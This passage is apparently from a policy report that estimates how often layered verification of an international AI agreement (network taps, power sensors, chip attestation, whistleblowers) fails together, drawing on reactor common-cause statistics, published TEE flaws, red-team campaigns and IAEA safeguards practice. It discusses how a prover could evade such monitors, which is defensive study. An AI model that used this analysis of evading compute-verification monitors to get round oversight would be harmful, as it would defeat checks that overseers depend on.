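Both 2026 entries come from Intel's list of security bulletins. TDX and SGX are Intel technologies, so an analyst would initially count both entries as single-vendor events. Researchers sometimes later find the same weakness in another vendor's product, so the count should allow for reclassification.

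### From events to alpha factors

Reactor analysts record such doubts in an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that an event disabled no components, one component, two, and so on. An event that certainly disabled two of three pumps gets (0, 0, 1, 0). If the records leave a 30% chance that the third pump would have failed too, the vector is (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3). To get the alpha factors, the analyst adds up the vectors for all events and divides each sum by the total number of events that disabled at least one component.

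The same method works for Intel, AMD and Nvidia as a group. The next table uses 14 named weaknesses from 2023 to 2026. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) presents five of them as affecting AMD but not Intel, Bryant's employer. The table also relies on two guesses, a 70% chance that TEE.fail's indirect effect on Nvidia should count as a failure and a 10% chance, for each of the April 2026 bulletins, that a second maker has the same weakness.

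| Weaknesses | One maker | Two makers | Three makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downfall, TDXdown, WireTap (Intel) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CacheWarp, EntrySign, RDSEED, RMPocalypse, SinkClose, StackWarp (AMD) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| TDXRay, SGX key disclosure (Intel, perhaps others) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Heckler, Battering RAM (Intel and AMD) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TEE.fail | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 10.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Dividing by 14 gives α1 = 0.771, α2 = 0.179 and α3 = 0.050. Suppose the prover has a 10% chance of defeating any one maker's hardware. The formula for staggered testing seems the better fit here, because research on any one of the three makers can reveal a flaw they all share. With this formula, the prover would have about a 0.8% chance of defeating all three, compared with 0.1% if the makers' flaws were independent.

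A single mistake in the vendor list can change the result. The timeline of confidential computing attacks on the blog Unmitigated Risk mentions Heckler only as an attack on Intel's TDX, but Heckler's discoverers also demonstrated it against AMD. An analyst who relied on the timeline would count Heckler as a single-vendor event, and α2 would fall from 0.179 to 0.107.

### Discounting events that may not apply

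Computers in a commercial cloud and devices under a treaty face different threats. NUREG/CR-5485 gives a method for handling this kind of mismatch. When analysts borrow an event from another plant, they rate from 0 to 1 how well its cause, coupling factor and failure mode each apply to their own plant, then weight the event by the product of the three ratings.

For TEE.fail, the cause is physical tampering, which would score 1 if the prover had unsupervised access to the machines and perhaps 0.2 if the machines sat in sealed enclosures that inspectors checked at random. The coupling factor is the memory interface, which would score 1 if both verification devices used the affected kind of memory and 0 if one of them kept all its data inside a single chip. The failure mode is a forged statement about what the chips ran, and it scores 1 because this is how a violation would escape detection.

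Many published flaws would score much lower on failure mode. Some only make a device crash, and a verifier would notice if a tap stopped producing output. The RDSEED flaw is more worrying. Bryant explains that under heavy load, the affected AMD processors could return zeros instead of random numbers while reporting success. A device that relied on those numbers for its keys or its random samples would appear to work normally.

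If sealed enclosures reduce the weight of the three physical attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) to 0.2, the counts become 10 events that affect one maker, 1.46 that affect two and 0.14 that affect all three. The chance that the prover can defeat all three makers then falls from 0.8% to about 0.4%. This probably understates the benefit, because the calculation keeps the chance of defeating each individual maker at 10%, and the enclosures should lower that too.

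### How the choice of list changes the answer

A list of famous vulnerabilities will overrepresent those that affect several large companies, because these get names, websites and press coverage, while a flaw in one company's firmware usually gets only a line in an advisory. Bryant's five examples are biased in the opposite direction, since he was looking for problems that Intel did not have.

The third row of the table adds the 183 firmware flaws in Intel's totals to the 14 named weaknesses, assuming that the two lists do not overlap and that none of the 183 was shared.

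| Events counted | α2 | α3 | All three makers defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine named weaknesses, without Bryant's five | 0.278 | 0.078 | 1.1% |
| All 14 named weaknesses | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.8% |
| The 14, plus 183 firmware flaws | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.15% |
| Independence | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

An analyst could defend any of the first three rows, and the first result is more than seven times the third. The long list is the least biased toward famous flaws, but it probably undercounts shared ones because company staff found 146 of its 183 flaws. An AMD engineer who finds a flaw in AMD's firmware has little reason to check Intel's for it, and often could not, because much of the code is private. If the analyst added only the 37 flaws that outsiders found, about 6% of events would be shared, compared with 1.6% on the full list and 23% among the 14 named weaknesses.

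The record is even thinner for hardware than for firmware. According to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025), only 21 of the 374 were in hardware. Bryant says that Intel's own researchers found all 21 and that hardware flaws are among the hardest to discover. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading security laboratories to attack their products. A low count for a company could mean that its chips are secure or that few people have tested them.

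Researchers also follow one another. TEE.fail came weeks after Battering RAM and WireTap, and all three exploit physical access to memory. An analyst could reasonably treat them as one discovery, which would reduce the number of observations from 14 to 12 but leave the chance of defeating all three makers at about 0.8%. Even if the 14 named weaknesses were a random sample and TEE.fail certainly counted against all three makers, one such event in 14 would be consistent with a true share from about 0.2% to 34%.

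### Published flaws and usable evasions

To evade verification with a published flaw, the prover would have to exploit it in every relevant machine for months and keep the forged records consistent with everything else the verifier sees. Impact vectors can account for this difficulty by including the probability that an event disables nothing. If nine in ten flaws of every kind were useless for evasion, the chance of defeating any one maker would fall, but the alpha factors would not change, because the discount would apply equally to single-maker and shared flaws. The alpha factors would change if shared flaws were harder or easier to exploit than single-maker flaws.

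How long a flaw stays open also matters. Companies can often fix firmware with an update, but Baker and colleagues note that hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Only 1.6% of the flaws on the long list are shared, but if shared flaws stayed open for five years on average and single-maker flaws for three months, about a quarter of the flaws open on a typical day would be shared. A prover can exploit only the flaws that are open during the violation, so alpha factors estimated from a count of discoveries could be far too low.

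A rate per year may be more useful than a share of events. Heckler, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each attacked the confidential computing of at least two makers between 2023 and 2025, a rate of about one attack a year. We should expect several during an agreement that lasts a decade. A flaw that the prover finds first is more dangerous than a public one, because the verifier can respond to a public flaw, for instance by sealing the machines, relying more on other layers or asking for a pause.

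If shared flaws become public once a year on average, and the prover knows about each one six months earlier, then at any given time it knows of an average of 0.5 undisclosed shared flaws. If each flaw has a 5% chance of giving the prover a working joint evasion, the verifier should put the probability that the prover has one at about 2.5%. The six months and the 5% are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out flaws that never become public, including any that only the prover ever finds.

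### AI systems that find flaws

These rates come from a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. AI systems that find flaws quickly could make the rates out of date, because a prover could use one to discover a shared weakness before anyone else does.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. In the Intel report, a Google engineer says Google and Intel used Gemini models to look for vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX. Whether AI raises the risk of a joint evasion depends on who finds the flaws first.

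Suppose AI increases the number of shared flaws that become public each year from one to four. If the prover still learns of each one six months early, the probability that it has a joint evasion rises from 2.5% to about 10%. If defenders use AI to cut the prover's head start to six weeks, the probability stays at about 2.5%. Speed helps defenders less when the flaw is in hardware, because they may know about it for years without being able to remove it.

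AI could also change the proportion of flaws that several makers share. Checking whether a weakness in one company's chips exists in another's takes expert time, and many researchers stop after the first success. If AI makes the second check much faster, the published share of multi-vendor flaws will rise even if the chips are no more alike than before. But a prover would benefit from the same faster check, so the rise would reflect more than better records. An alpha factor estimated from years when humans did most of the searching is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for this group of devices.

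### Which layers the rate describes

A cross-vendor rate is most relevant to two layers that both rely on commercial security chips. For example, on-chip attestation could depend on Nvidia's confidential computing, while the cluster that analyses power readings runs on Intel processors. If each device misses 10% of violations, the alpha factors from the 14 named weaknesses give a 2.1% chance that both miss the same violation. The long list gives 1.1%, close to the 1% expected if the misses were independent. Both figures would be less relevant to a simple, purpose-built network tap that used neither company's chips, and the coupling applicability would be low.

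Shared hardware vulnerabilities have almost no bearing on whether hardware verification and whistleblowers fail together, because an employee who reports a violation doesn't depend on a memory interface or a supplier's firmware. If a whistleblower programme independently misses 60% of violations, adding it lowers the 2.1% to 1.3% and the 1.1% to 0.6%. Data on chip flaws can't improve the estimate of that 60%.

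The remaining link between the two is the staff who would carry out the attack. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as taking three minutes, but a prover that had to tamper with thousands of servers would need many people. If a key from one machine could forge records for all the others, a few trusted technicians could be enough.

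## Updating dependence estimates from joint red-team campaigns

Before anyone has tested the layers, a verifier can estimate their dependence from checklists and published chip flaws. Once prototypes exist, the verifier can improve that estimate by asking a red team (testers who play the adversary) to try to cheat.

Testing each layer separately cannot reveal dependence. If each layer of the running example misses ten of 100 mock violations in its own trials, all three might miss the same ten, or their misses might not overlap at all. The joint miss probability could be anything from zero to 10%, and more separate trials would not narrow that range.

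### One team against every layer

In a joint campaign, a single red team tries to hide a mock violation, such as an undeclared training run, from all the layers at once. The organisers record which layers each attempt evaded, so they can count directly how often layers miss the same attempt. With three layers, each attempt has eight possible results, from three alarms to none.

Organisers should continue each red-team attempt after the first alarm. If they stop when the tap raises an alarm, they can't learn whether the sensors would have missed the violation. The people reading each layer's output should work separately, without knowing which weeks contain an attempt. Organisers can then also use the weeks without an attempt to measure how often the layers raise false alarms together.

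The team should also record how it got past each layer. If an attempt beats the tap with one trick and the sensors with an unrelated one, analysts should count it as two single failures when they estimate alpha factors. Reactor analysts can mostly ignore such coincidences because pumps rarely fail. But if three independent layers each miss one violation in ten, about 10% of the attempts that evade at least one layer will evade exactly two. An analyst who counted all of these as shared failures would wrongly conclude that the layers were dependent.

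Recording only whether the violation escaped leaves out how many layers each attempt got past. For a verifier, sixty attempts without a joint miss are less reassuring if ten of them got past two layers than if none did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini discuss this problem for software with redundant channels in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*. They point out that standard inference from whole-system tests ignores the system's structure, and they extend it to use that structure.

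Personnel layers are harder to include in joint campaigns. A mock violation tests a whistleblower programme only if employees think it is real, so the organisers would have to deceive them. These campaigns will probably cover the technical layers first.

### Adding the results to a prior

Suppose a campaign produces 12 evasions, meaning attempts that got past at least one layer. Seven got past only one layer, three got past two, and two got past all three. The simplest estimate of α3 is 2/12, or 0.167, but one more triple evasion would raise it to 0.23. Bayesian updating makes the estimate less sensitive to a single evasion by combining the counts with an earlier estimate, called the prior.

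The usual prior for alpha factors is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of proportions that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each proportion, and each parameter works like a count of imaginary earlier events. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors and Causal Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reprints the parameters behind the generic alpha factors used earlier, which are 15.2, 0.3872 and 0.4128 for three components. The update takes four steps.

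1. Add up the prior parameters. They total 16, so the prior weighs as much as 16 observed events. Dividing 0.4128 by 16 gives the generic α3 of 0.0258.
2. Add each observed count to the matching parameter. This gives 22.2, 3.3872 and 2.4128, which total 28.
3. Divide each by the total. The new means, called posterior means, are about 0.793 for α1, 0.121 for α2 and 0.086 for α3.
4. Put these into the formula for simultaneous tests, because every attempt challenged all the layers at once. With p held at 0.1, the probability that a shared cause defeats all three layers is

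0.1 × (3 × 0.086) / (0.793 + 2 × 0.121 + 3 × 0.086) ≈ 0.020

Before the campaign, this probability was 0.0072. The total probability of a joint miss, including the other routes, rises from 0.0085 to 0.022, so the estimated detection probability falls from about 99.2% to 97.8%.

Twelve evasions leave a lot of uncertainty about α3. There is a 90% probability that it lies between about 0.02 and 0.19. If α1 and α2 keep the same ratio to each other, the corresponding range for the chance that a shared cause defeats all three layers is about 0.5% to 3.8%.

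The calculation also needs a value for p, and estimating it requires the number of attempts as well as the 12 evasions. The evasions contain 19 individual misses, because each double counts twice and each triple three times. If each layer misses 10% of attempts, 19 misses would take about 63 attempts. If the team made only 20 attempts, each layer missed about 32% of them, and the same alpha factors would give a 6.3% probability of a shared failure of all three layers.

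If the layers were independent, we would expect 63 attempts to produce 1.7 double evasions but only 0.06 triple evasions. One or two of the three doubles may therefore be coincidences, while the triples are probably real shared failures. Counting two of the doubles as four single failures would leave the 0.020 estimate unchanged. If the verifier waited for two alarms before acting, the same recount would lower the share of violations on which it failed to act from 5.8% to 4.6%.

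### How much the answer depends on the prior

The generic prior dates from 1998 and reflects failures in US reactors from 1980 to 1995. The NRC later updated it with more recent data, and Ma and colleagues show that the average α3 had fallen to 0.0058 in the 2007 edition. They also found that the NRC's database software was still using the 2005 edition years later. The table shows the results of updating three priors with the same 12 evasions: the 1998 prior, the 2007 prior, and a uniform prior that treats every combination of alpha factors as equally likely.

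| Prior | Weight, in events | Shared failure of all three, before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, 1998 | 16 | 0.0072 | 0.020 |
| Generic, 2007 | 46 | 0.0017 | 0.010 |
| Uniform | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The highest result is more than three times the lowest, although the evidence is identical. The 2007 prior changes least in absolute terms because it has nearly four times the weight of the campaign. Reactor analysts are confident in it because it summarises many plant failures, but none of those plants had a tap or a power sensor. The 1998 prior is arguably better for AI verification simply because new data changes it sooner.

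With a long record, the prior hardly changes the estimate. In a worked example for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues have about 462 events, of which about seven disabled a pair. The counts alone give an α2 of 0.0157, and adding the prior gives 0.0162. A red team is unlikely to produce that many evasions, so the prior will matter more to its estimate.

### When nothing gets past all the layers

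Suppose a campaign ends without a joint evasion because another layer catches the violation all 30 times the team gets past the tap. If β were 9.5%, the chance of 30 tap misses with no shared cause would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. The verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that β is below about 9.5%.

This result is weak for the effort it requires. With p at 0.1, a β of 9.5% still allows a joint miss probability of about 1%, ten times the figure under independence. If the tap misses one attempt in ten, the team would need about 300 attempts to get past it 30 times.

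The result is weaker still if the 30 evasions are spread across the three layers. The 9.5% limit then applies to α3, the share of evasions that defeat all three. Each of these counts as three misses, while an evasion that defeats a single layer counts as one, so β could be as high as 24%.

A verifier can also estimate the joint miss probability directly, without β. After n attempts without a joint miss, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Three hundred such attempts give a limit of 1%, in line with the calculation from β. A verifier would need about 3,000 such attempts, or eight years at one a day, to show that the probability is below 0.001, the figure from multiplying the layers' miss probabilities.

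One joint miss during the campaign would raise the requirement to about 4,700 attempts. Salako and Zhao (2023) report a similar pattern for software whose tests may be correlated, where each additional failure significantly increases the testing needed to support the same claim.

A small campaign with no joint misses is therefore weak evidence that the layers are independent. If β is 0.1, a campaign of 60 attempts has a 52% chance of producing no joint miss. If the layers are independent, the chance is 94%, so this result should only slightly increase the verifier's confidence in independence. Replaying recorded traffic and power readings through the analysis software could supply thousands of attempts cheaply, but it would not test the devices or the people who install them.

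Because a clean campaign contains so little information, the prior again has a large effect. Each tap miss either had a shared cause or did not, so the Dirichlet distribution reduces to a beta distribution, which has two parameters. An analyst could borrow the generic prior for a pair of components, which has parameters of 0.47 for shared failures and 9.53 for the rest. After 30 clean misses, the average β is 0.47/40, or 1.2%. With a uniform prior, which sets both parameters to 1, the average is 1/32, or 3.1%. The joint miss probability for three layers is 0.21% with the generic prior and 0.40% with the uniform prior.

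More clean results lower both averages, but after 300 clean tap misses the second is still about twice the first (0.33% versus 0.15%).

### Assuming the worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only the beliefs they can defend instead of choosing a full prior, then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses this approach to find the lowest probability that software will keep working, given its past successes and failures.

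For the verification layers, suppose the analyst will say only that there is a probability θ that no shared cause exists, which would make β exactly zero. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value, b. If b is large, 30 clean misses almost rule it out. If b is very small, it does little harm. The worst case is in between, at the b that gives the largest value of

(1 − θ) × b × (1 − b)³⁰ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)³⁰]

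With θ at 50%, the worst b is about 4% and the average β after the campaign is at most 0.9%. With θ at 10%, the worst b is about 7% and the average is at most 3.5%. If the analyst assigns no probability to β being zero, the method gives no useful limit, because the prior could put all its weight on one high value, which no data would change.

The form of the belief matters too. Suppose the analyst says only that they are 80% confident that β is at most 5%. The worst prior consistent with this puts that 80% at exactly 5%, and the average β after 30 clean misses can be as high as 5.3%. The campaign has hardly helped, because the analyst never claimed that β might be much lower than 5%.

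The result therefore still depends on prior beliefs, but the method reduces them to one or two numbers that treaty parties can argue about. A θ of 50% might be reasonable for a tap and a whistleblower programme, but it would be hard to defend for a tap and a power sensor that run the same firmware. If two governments can't agree on θ, they can still see how much their disagreement affects the result. *A robust Bayesian approach to modeling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, a journal article from Idaho National Laboratory, similarly carries the analyst's uncertainty through every level of the model and treats the outcome as a full sensitivity analysis.

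### Teams that learn and flaws that get repaired

The updates above assume that attempts are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. A red team will violate this assumption because it learns. Suppose the last four of the 12 attempts consisted of both triple evasions, one double and one single. Triple evasions would then account for 67% of the individual misses in those four attempts, compared with 32% over the whole campaign. A prover with years to prepare would resemble the team at the end of the campaign more than at the start, so the verifier should give the later attempts more weight.

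Teams also reuse ideas. If the 30 clean tap evasions were variations on six ideas, the verifier has closer to six observations than 30, and the upper limit on β rises from 9.5% to 39%. The organisers can reduce this repetition by using several teams that don't share notes.

Statistical methods can partly relax the independence assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let assessors include their doubts about independence in a conservative calculation, and derive limits on the failure probability after failure-free tests. In their 2023 work, they treat the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. This suits a red team that has just found a trick and tries it again, but is less suited to one that improves steadily over months.

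If the team finds a joint evasion, the verifier will fix the flaw, and the record will no longer describe the current system. But deleting the repaired failures from the counts can make the verifier more confident in its system just after learning how to defeat it. In the example, deleting both triple evasions would leave seven singles and three doubles, and the estimated probability of a shared failure would drop to 0.0041, below the 0.0072 from before the campaign.

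The two evasions are still evidence about the designers, who left at least two shared flaws and may have left more. One compromise is to count each repaired flaw at half weight, to allow for failed repairs and similar flaws elsewhere, which gives an estimate of 0.013. The half weight is a guess, and a second campaign against the repaired system would give a better estimate, particularly if a new team ran it.

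### Testers weaker than a state

The less capable a red team is, the less we learn from its failures. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, compare a government that cheats on a treaty with the thieves and saboteurs that ordinary nuclear security has to stop. They estimate that a government can draw on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. The government also owns the building, employs the staff, and often has unsupervised access to the inspectors' equipment.

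Suppose the verifier starts with a 5% credence that a joint evasion exists. If a weak team that would find an existing evasion only 20% of the time finds nothing, the credence should fall to 4.0%. If the team would have found it 90% of the time, the credence should fall to 0.5%. One very capable campaign may therefore be more informative than several ordinary ones, which could all miss the same evasion for the same reason.

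The organisers could bring the team closer to a real prover by giving it the design files, spare devices to take apart, control of the building and the operators' help. They could also let it rehearse in private, as a prover would, and count only its final attempts. A team with these advantages may still lack the skills of a large intelligence agency. Governments might lend agency staff to a campaign, but they would be reluctant to reveal their best techniques to a rival, so a published miss rate would probably be too low.

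### Seal tests and inspection exercises

The closest precedents are tests of security seals by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A seal on a door or container is supposed to show whether anyone has opened it, and an attacker defeats the seal by opening and resealing it without leaving evidence that an inspector would notice. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that the team learned how to defeat all 94 seal designs it studied. These were commercial and US government designs, both passive and electronic, and many were used in critical applications. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, then assessed another 198 more thoroughly.

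Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that attacks on the seals took from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar of a seal's cost added less than a second to the average. Johnston and Maerli add that the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted, with only minor changes, at least two seals developed for domestic use in the United States. Those seals were therefore not designed to resist tampering by governments.

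These tests covered single devices, so they don't measure how often a seal and another safeguard would fail together. They do cast doubt on the assumed miss probability of 0.1. If skilled attackers with physical access could defeat nine in ten of the devices in each of three layers, the joint miss probability would be 73% even if the layers were independent. The first rounds should therefore test each layer separately, which is cheap, so that its worst flaws can be fixed. Joint campaigns become worthwhile once the individual layers are reasonably good, and testers should check early in those campaigns whether one technique opens the enclosures of both the tap and the sensors.

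Arms-control exercises have tested several inspection methods together, but with very few attempts. In 2009 Norway and the United Kingdom rehearsed dismantling a mock nuclear weapon, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing the inspectors. In 2014 the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty staged a suspected nuclear test in Jordan, and inspectors spent about five weeks investigating it with most of the techniques the treaty allows. Exercises like these can test whether procedures work and what the host will let inspectors see, but each scenario provides only one attempt for estimating the joint miss probability. Even complete success would show only that this probability is below 95%, at 95% confidence.

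AI verification had not reached this stage when Baker and colleagues published their proposal in 2025. They listed pilot programmes and red teaming as open challenges, and suggested that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could provide the red teams. The first joint campaign can be small and still be useful. If a shared flaw let 5% of attempts past every layer, sixty attempts would have a 95% chance of exposing it, though they could not show that the layers are independent.

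## How nuclear safeguards combine measures and treat independence

Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running example of layered verification applied to governments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Agency compares accounting records with its own measurements, seals containers, films storage halls, takes environmental samples, and studies satellite images and tips from other states. It calculates probabilities for only some of these measures, and it deals with dependence between measures in several ways.

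### How many items to check

The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines detection probability as the probability of identifying an event of safeguards interest, such as the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The non-detection probability, which safeguards texts write as β, is one minus the detection probability. This β is the miss probability from the earlier sections and is unrelated to the beta factor.

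Suppose a store holds 300 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter has to empty eight cans and falsify the records for them. If inspectors pick n of the N cans at random, any one emptied can escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the Agency's sampling formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

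With N = 300, d = 8 and β = 0.1, the result is 75.03, which the Agency's rule rounds up to 76 cans. The glossary lists low, medium and high verification levels, with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. For this store, these levels require 9, 25 and 76 cans.

The formula treats the eight escapes as independent, which is not quite true. Inspectors don't check the same can twice, so if one emptied can escapes, the others are slightly more likely to be in the sample. This dependence slightly helps the verifier. The exact non-detection probability for 76 cans is 9.4%, compared with 9.7% from the formula.

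A more serious form of dependence arises in the measurements. Inspectors have to pick a falsified can and then recognise that plutonium is missing. The diverter can make the shortfall harder to recognise by taking only 80 g from each of 100 cans. A sample of 76 would include about 25 of these cans, each missing 8% of its plutonium. Suppose the instrument has a standard error of 5%. Under the Agency's procedure, inspectors flag a can only if it measures more than three standard errors below its declared content, so they would flag about 6% of the falsified cans they measured.

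If the measurement errors are independent from can to can, the 25 opportunities together give a detection probability of about 81%. If instead one bad calibration causes the whole error, every reading is off by the same proportion, and the probability stays at about 6%. The Agency calls such errors systematic and notes that repeating the measurement does not reduce them. A bad calibration is thus a common-cause failure within a single instrument. Inspectors can correct part of the error by measuring standards of known content, but some usually remains.

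Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, tested some other assumptions behind these calculations. They examined what happens if the diverter takes unequal amounts from different items, and they removed plates from fuel elements to see how well a handheld detector registered the missing plates. They found that the effectiveness of measurements meant to reveal partly emptied items was considerably more complicated than in the standard model.

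### Combining groups of items

Inspectors divide a facility's material into strata, groups of similar items that they can measure in similar ways. A diverter could take part of a significant quantity from each of several strata. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, calculate the chance of detecting this by multiplying the non-detection probabilities:

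combined detection = 1 − (1 − DP₁)(1 − DP₂) … (1 − DPₛ)

DP₁ is the detection probability in the first stratum, and so on. Bevill and colleagues assume the diverter will choose the split that gives the lowest result, so they search all the splits for the worst case.

In the example, a uranium enrichment plant has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched and 600 of natural. The diverter does best by taking about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched cylinders and 20% from the depleted ones. An enriched cylinder holds 0.8 of a significant quantity, so the diverter can get the larger part by emptying just one. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, which gives them an 8.8% chance of detecting this. The chance of detecting the diversion from the depleted cylinders is 2.6%, and the two probabilities combine to 11.2%.

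This calculation assumes independence at two points. Multiplying across strata requires that a miss in one stratum doesn't make a miss in another more likely. Inspectors can easily ensure this for item selection by drawing a separate random sample from each stratum. Within a stratum, Bevill and colleagues assume that measurement errors are random, so the formula doesn't account for a badly calibrated instrument. If inspectors use the same faulty instrument on the enriched and depleted cylinders, misses in the two strata are also no longer independent.

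The worst-case search protects against a clever diverter by finding the split that most favours the diverter. It does not protect against this kind of dependence, because it would still multiply two probabilities that share a cause. An analyst could rerun the calculation with the calibration error fixed at several plausible values, then average the results. The shock model treated a hidden capability the same way.

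### Combining inspections with continuous monitoring

A radiation detector or a load cell can run all year, while inspectors visit only occasionally. In *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, Jarman and Smith (2016) consider equipment that would belong to the inspectorate and measure all declared material flowing through a facility. They use simple scenarios of material loss to compare the equipment's detection probability over time with that of ordinary sampling, and conclude that the two probabilities can be combined "rather easily".

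The easiest way to combine equipment and inspections is to multiply their non-detection probabilities, which assumes that the two miss diversions for unrelated reasons.

The assumption that process monitoring and material accounting fail independently depends partly on who owns the monitoring equipment. Process monitoring has traditionally relied on the operator's own measurements, which an operator could falsify to match the false accounts that inspectors later examine. Equipment owned by the inspectorate removes this shared weakness, but both measures would still miss material that never entered the declared flow. Both also stop if the state turns off the equipment and sends the inspectors home.

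Timing also matters because some evidence disappears. The IAEA bases the chance of detecting an event on how often inspectors act and how long the evidence lasts. If inspectors visit every three months and the evidence lasts one month, there is a one-in-three chance that evidence of a randomly timed event will still exist when they arrive. Continuous recording complements inspections in this respect because it covers the time between visits.

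### Seals, cameras and the rule for dual systems

Remeasuring every item at each visit would be slow, so inspectors seal or film material they have already measured. The Agency calls this containment and surveillance. Containment means physical barriers such as walls and lids, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance mostly means cameras. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors can keep relying on the earlier measurement. The Agency calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge.

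The IAEA normally uses two measures at once for nuclear material that is very hard to measure again. Its 2022 glossary recommends dual measures "if verification of nuclear material is difficult", to increase confidence and reduce the need for re-verification, but does not define how separate the two measures must be. The 2001 edition requires each plausible diversion path to have two devices that are "functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure ...". The shorter 2022 wording doesn't show that the IAEA dropped this requirement, since the glossary only explains terms and has no legal force.

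The 2001 edition gives two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance, as examples of a dual system. It distinguishes these from adding a similar device as a backup. Two cameras in one storage hall would be a backup, because a power cut that turned off the lights would blind both. A camera and a seal would qualify as a dual system if darkness affected only the camera and no single trick defeated both.

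This rule handles dependence through design rather than estimation. The Agency requires that the seal and the camera have no shared way of failing, which amounts to setting the beta factor to zero, and it must then ensure that the installation meets the requirement. This is more practical than estimating a small beta factor from a record with no joint failures, and it gives the designer something specific to fix, such as the lighting or a shared power supply.

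The independence requirement is yes-or-no, so if an analyst overlooks a cause of failure that two devices share, the pair is still labelled independent. For example, two types of seal may have different electronics but the same enclosure, or the same inspector may check both. The Agency has experts assess the vulnerability of its equipment before approving it, but they can miss a shared flaw if they test devices one at a time.

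An unnoticed shared cause does further harm because the Agency re-measures less when it has a dual system. Suppose a single device misses 10% of diversions and inspectors also re-measure enough items to detect half of them. If the two measures are independent, together they miss 5%. Now suppose a second device of the same quality lets the inspectors re-measure less, so that they detect only 20%. The system then misses 0.8% if the two devices are independent and 1.4% if the beta factor is 0.1, both well below the original 5%. On these assumed figures, the change makes detection worse only if the beta factor exceeds about 0.61, so the Agency can still benefit from the second device despite considerable dependence.

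The 2001 edition also requires that, for a dual system to give an acceptable result, both devices work as specified, confirm the operator's declarations, and show no sign of tampering. If either device fails any of these conditions, inspectors follow up, which corresponds to the one-alarm rule. The Agency can accept the extra false alarms because it does not treat an anomaly as an accusation, and inspectors can usually resolve one by measuring the material again.

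### Paths to a weapon

Counting cans of nuclear material in a declared store does not reveal plutonium that the state makes somewhere else. Iraq's secret programme, which the Agency failed to detect before the early 1990s, showed that inspections at declared facilities shared this limitation. The Agency has since looked more closely at a state's nuclear activities as a whole.

The Agency's main planning tool is acquisition path analysis. Analysts list the technically plausible sequences of steps by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable material. A path might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at an undeclared site. Analysts do not consider whether the state wants a weapon. The Agency uses the analysis to set technical objectives for each state, then chooses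 measures to meet them.

Listner, Canty and colleagues propose a mathematical version in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Listner and colleagues presented it at an IAEA symposium in October 2014. They draw a network whose points are forms of material and whose links are processes, each of which is a diversion, an undeclared import, the misuse of a declared facility, or work at a secret one. Experts grade how difficult, slow and expensive each process would be. A computer then finds every path to weapons-usable material and multiplies the non-detection probabilities along each one.

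If the three steps in the spent-fuel example have non-detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and detection at each step is independent, the state completes the path undetected with probability 0.24. If the same few engineers carried out all three steps and kept them equally secret, that probability could be as high as 0.5. A longer path therefore reduces the verifier's risk only if each step creates a new opportunity for detection.

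The proposal then treats the state and the inspectors as players in a game. A state gains more from an easy path than from a difficult one, and loses if the inspectors catch it. Suppose an easy path is worth 1 to the state, a difficult one is worth 0.5, and detection is worth −0.3. With the non-detection probability of 0.24 from above, the easy path has an expected value of 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.76, or 0.012. If the difficult path has a non-detection probability of 0.5, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.10, so the state would choose it. Listner and colleagues therefore keep the less attractive paths in the analysis.

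### Putting numbers on undeclared activities

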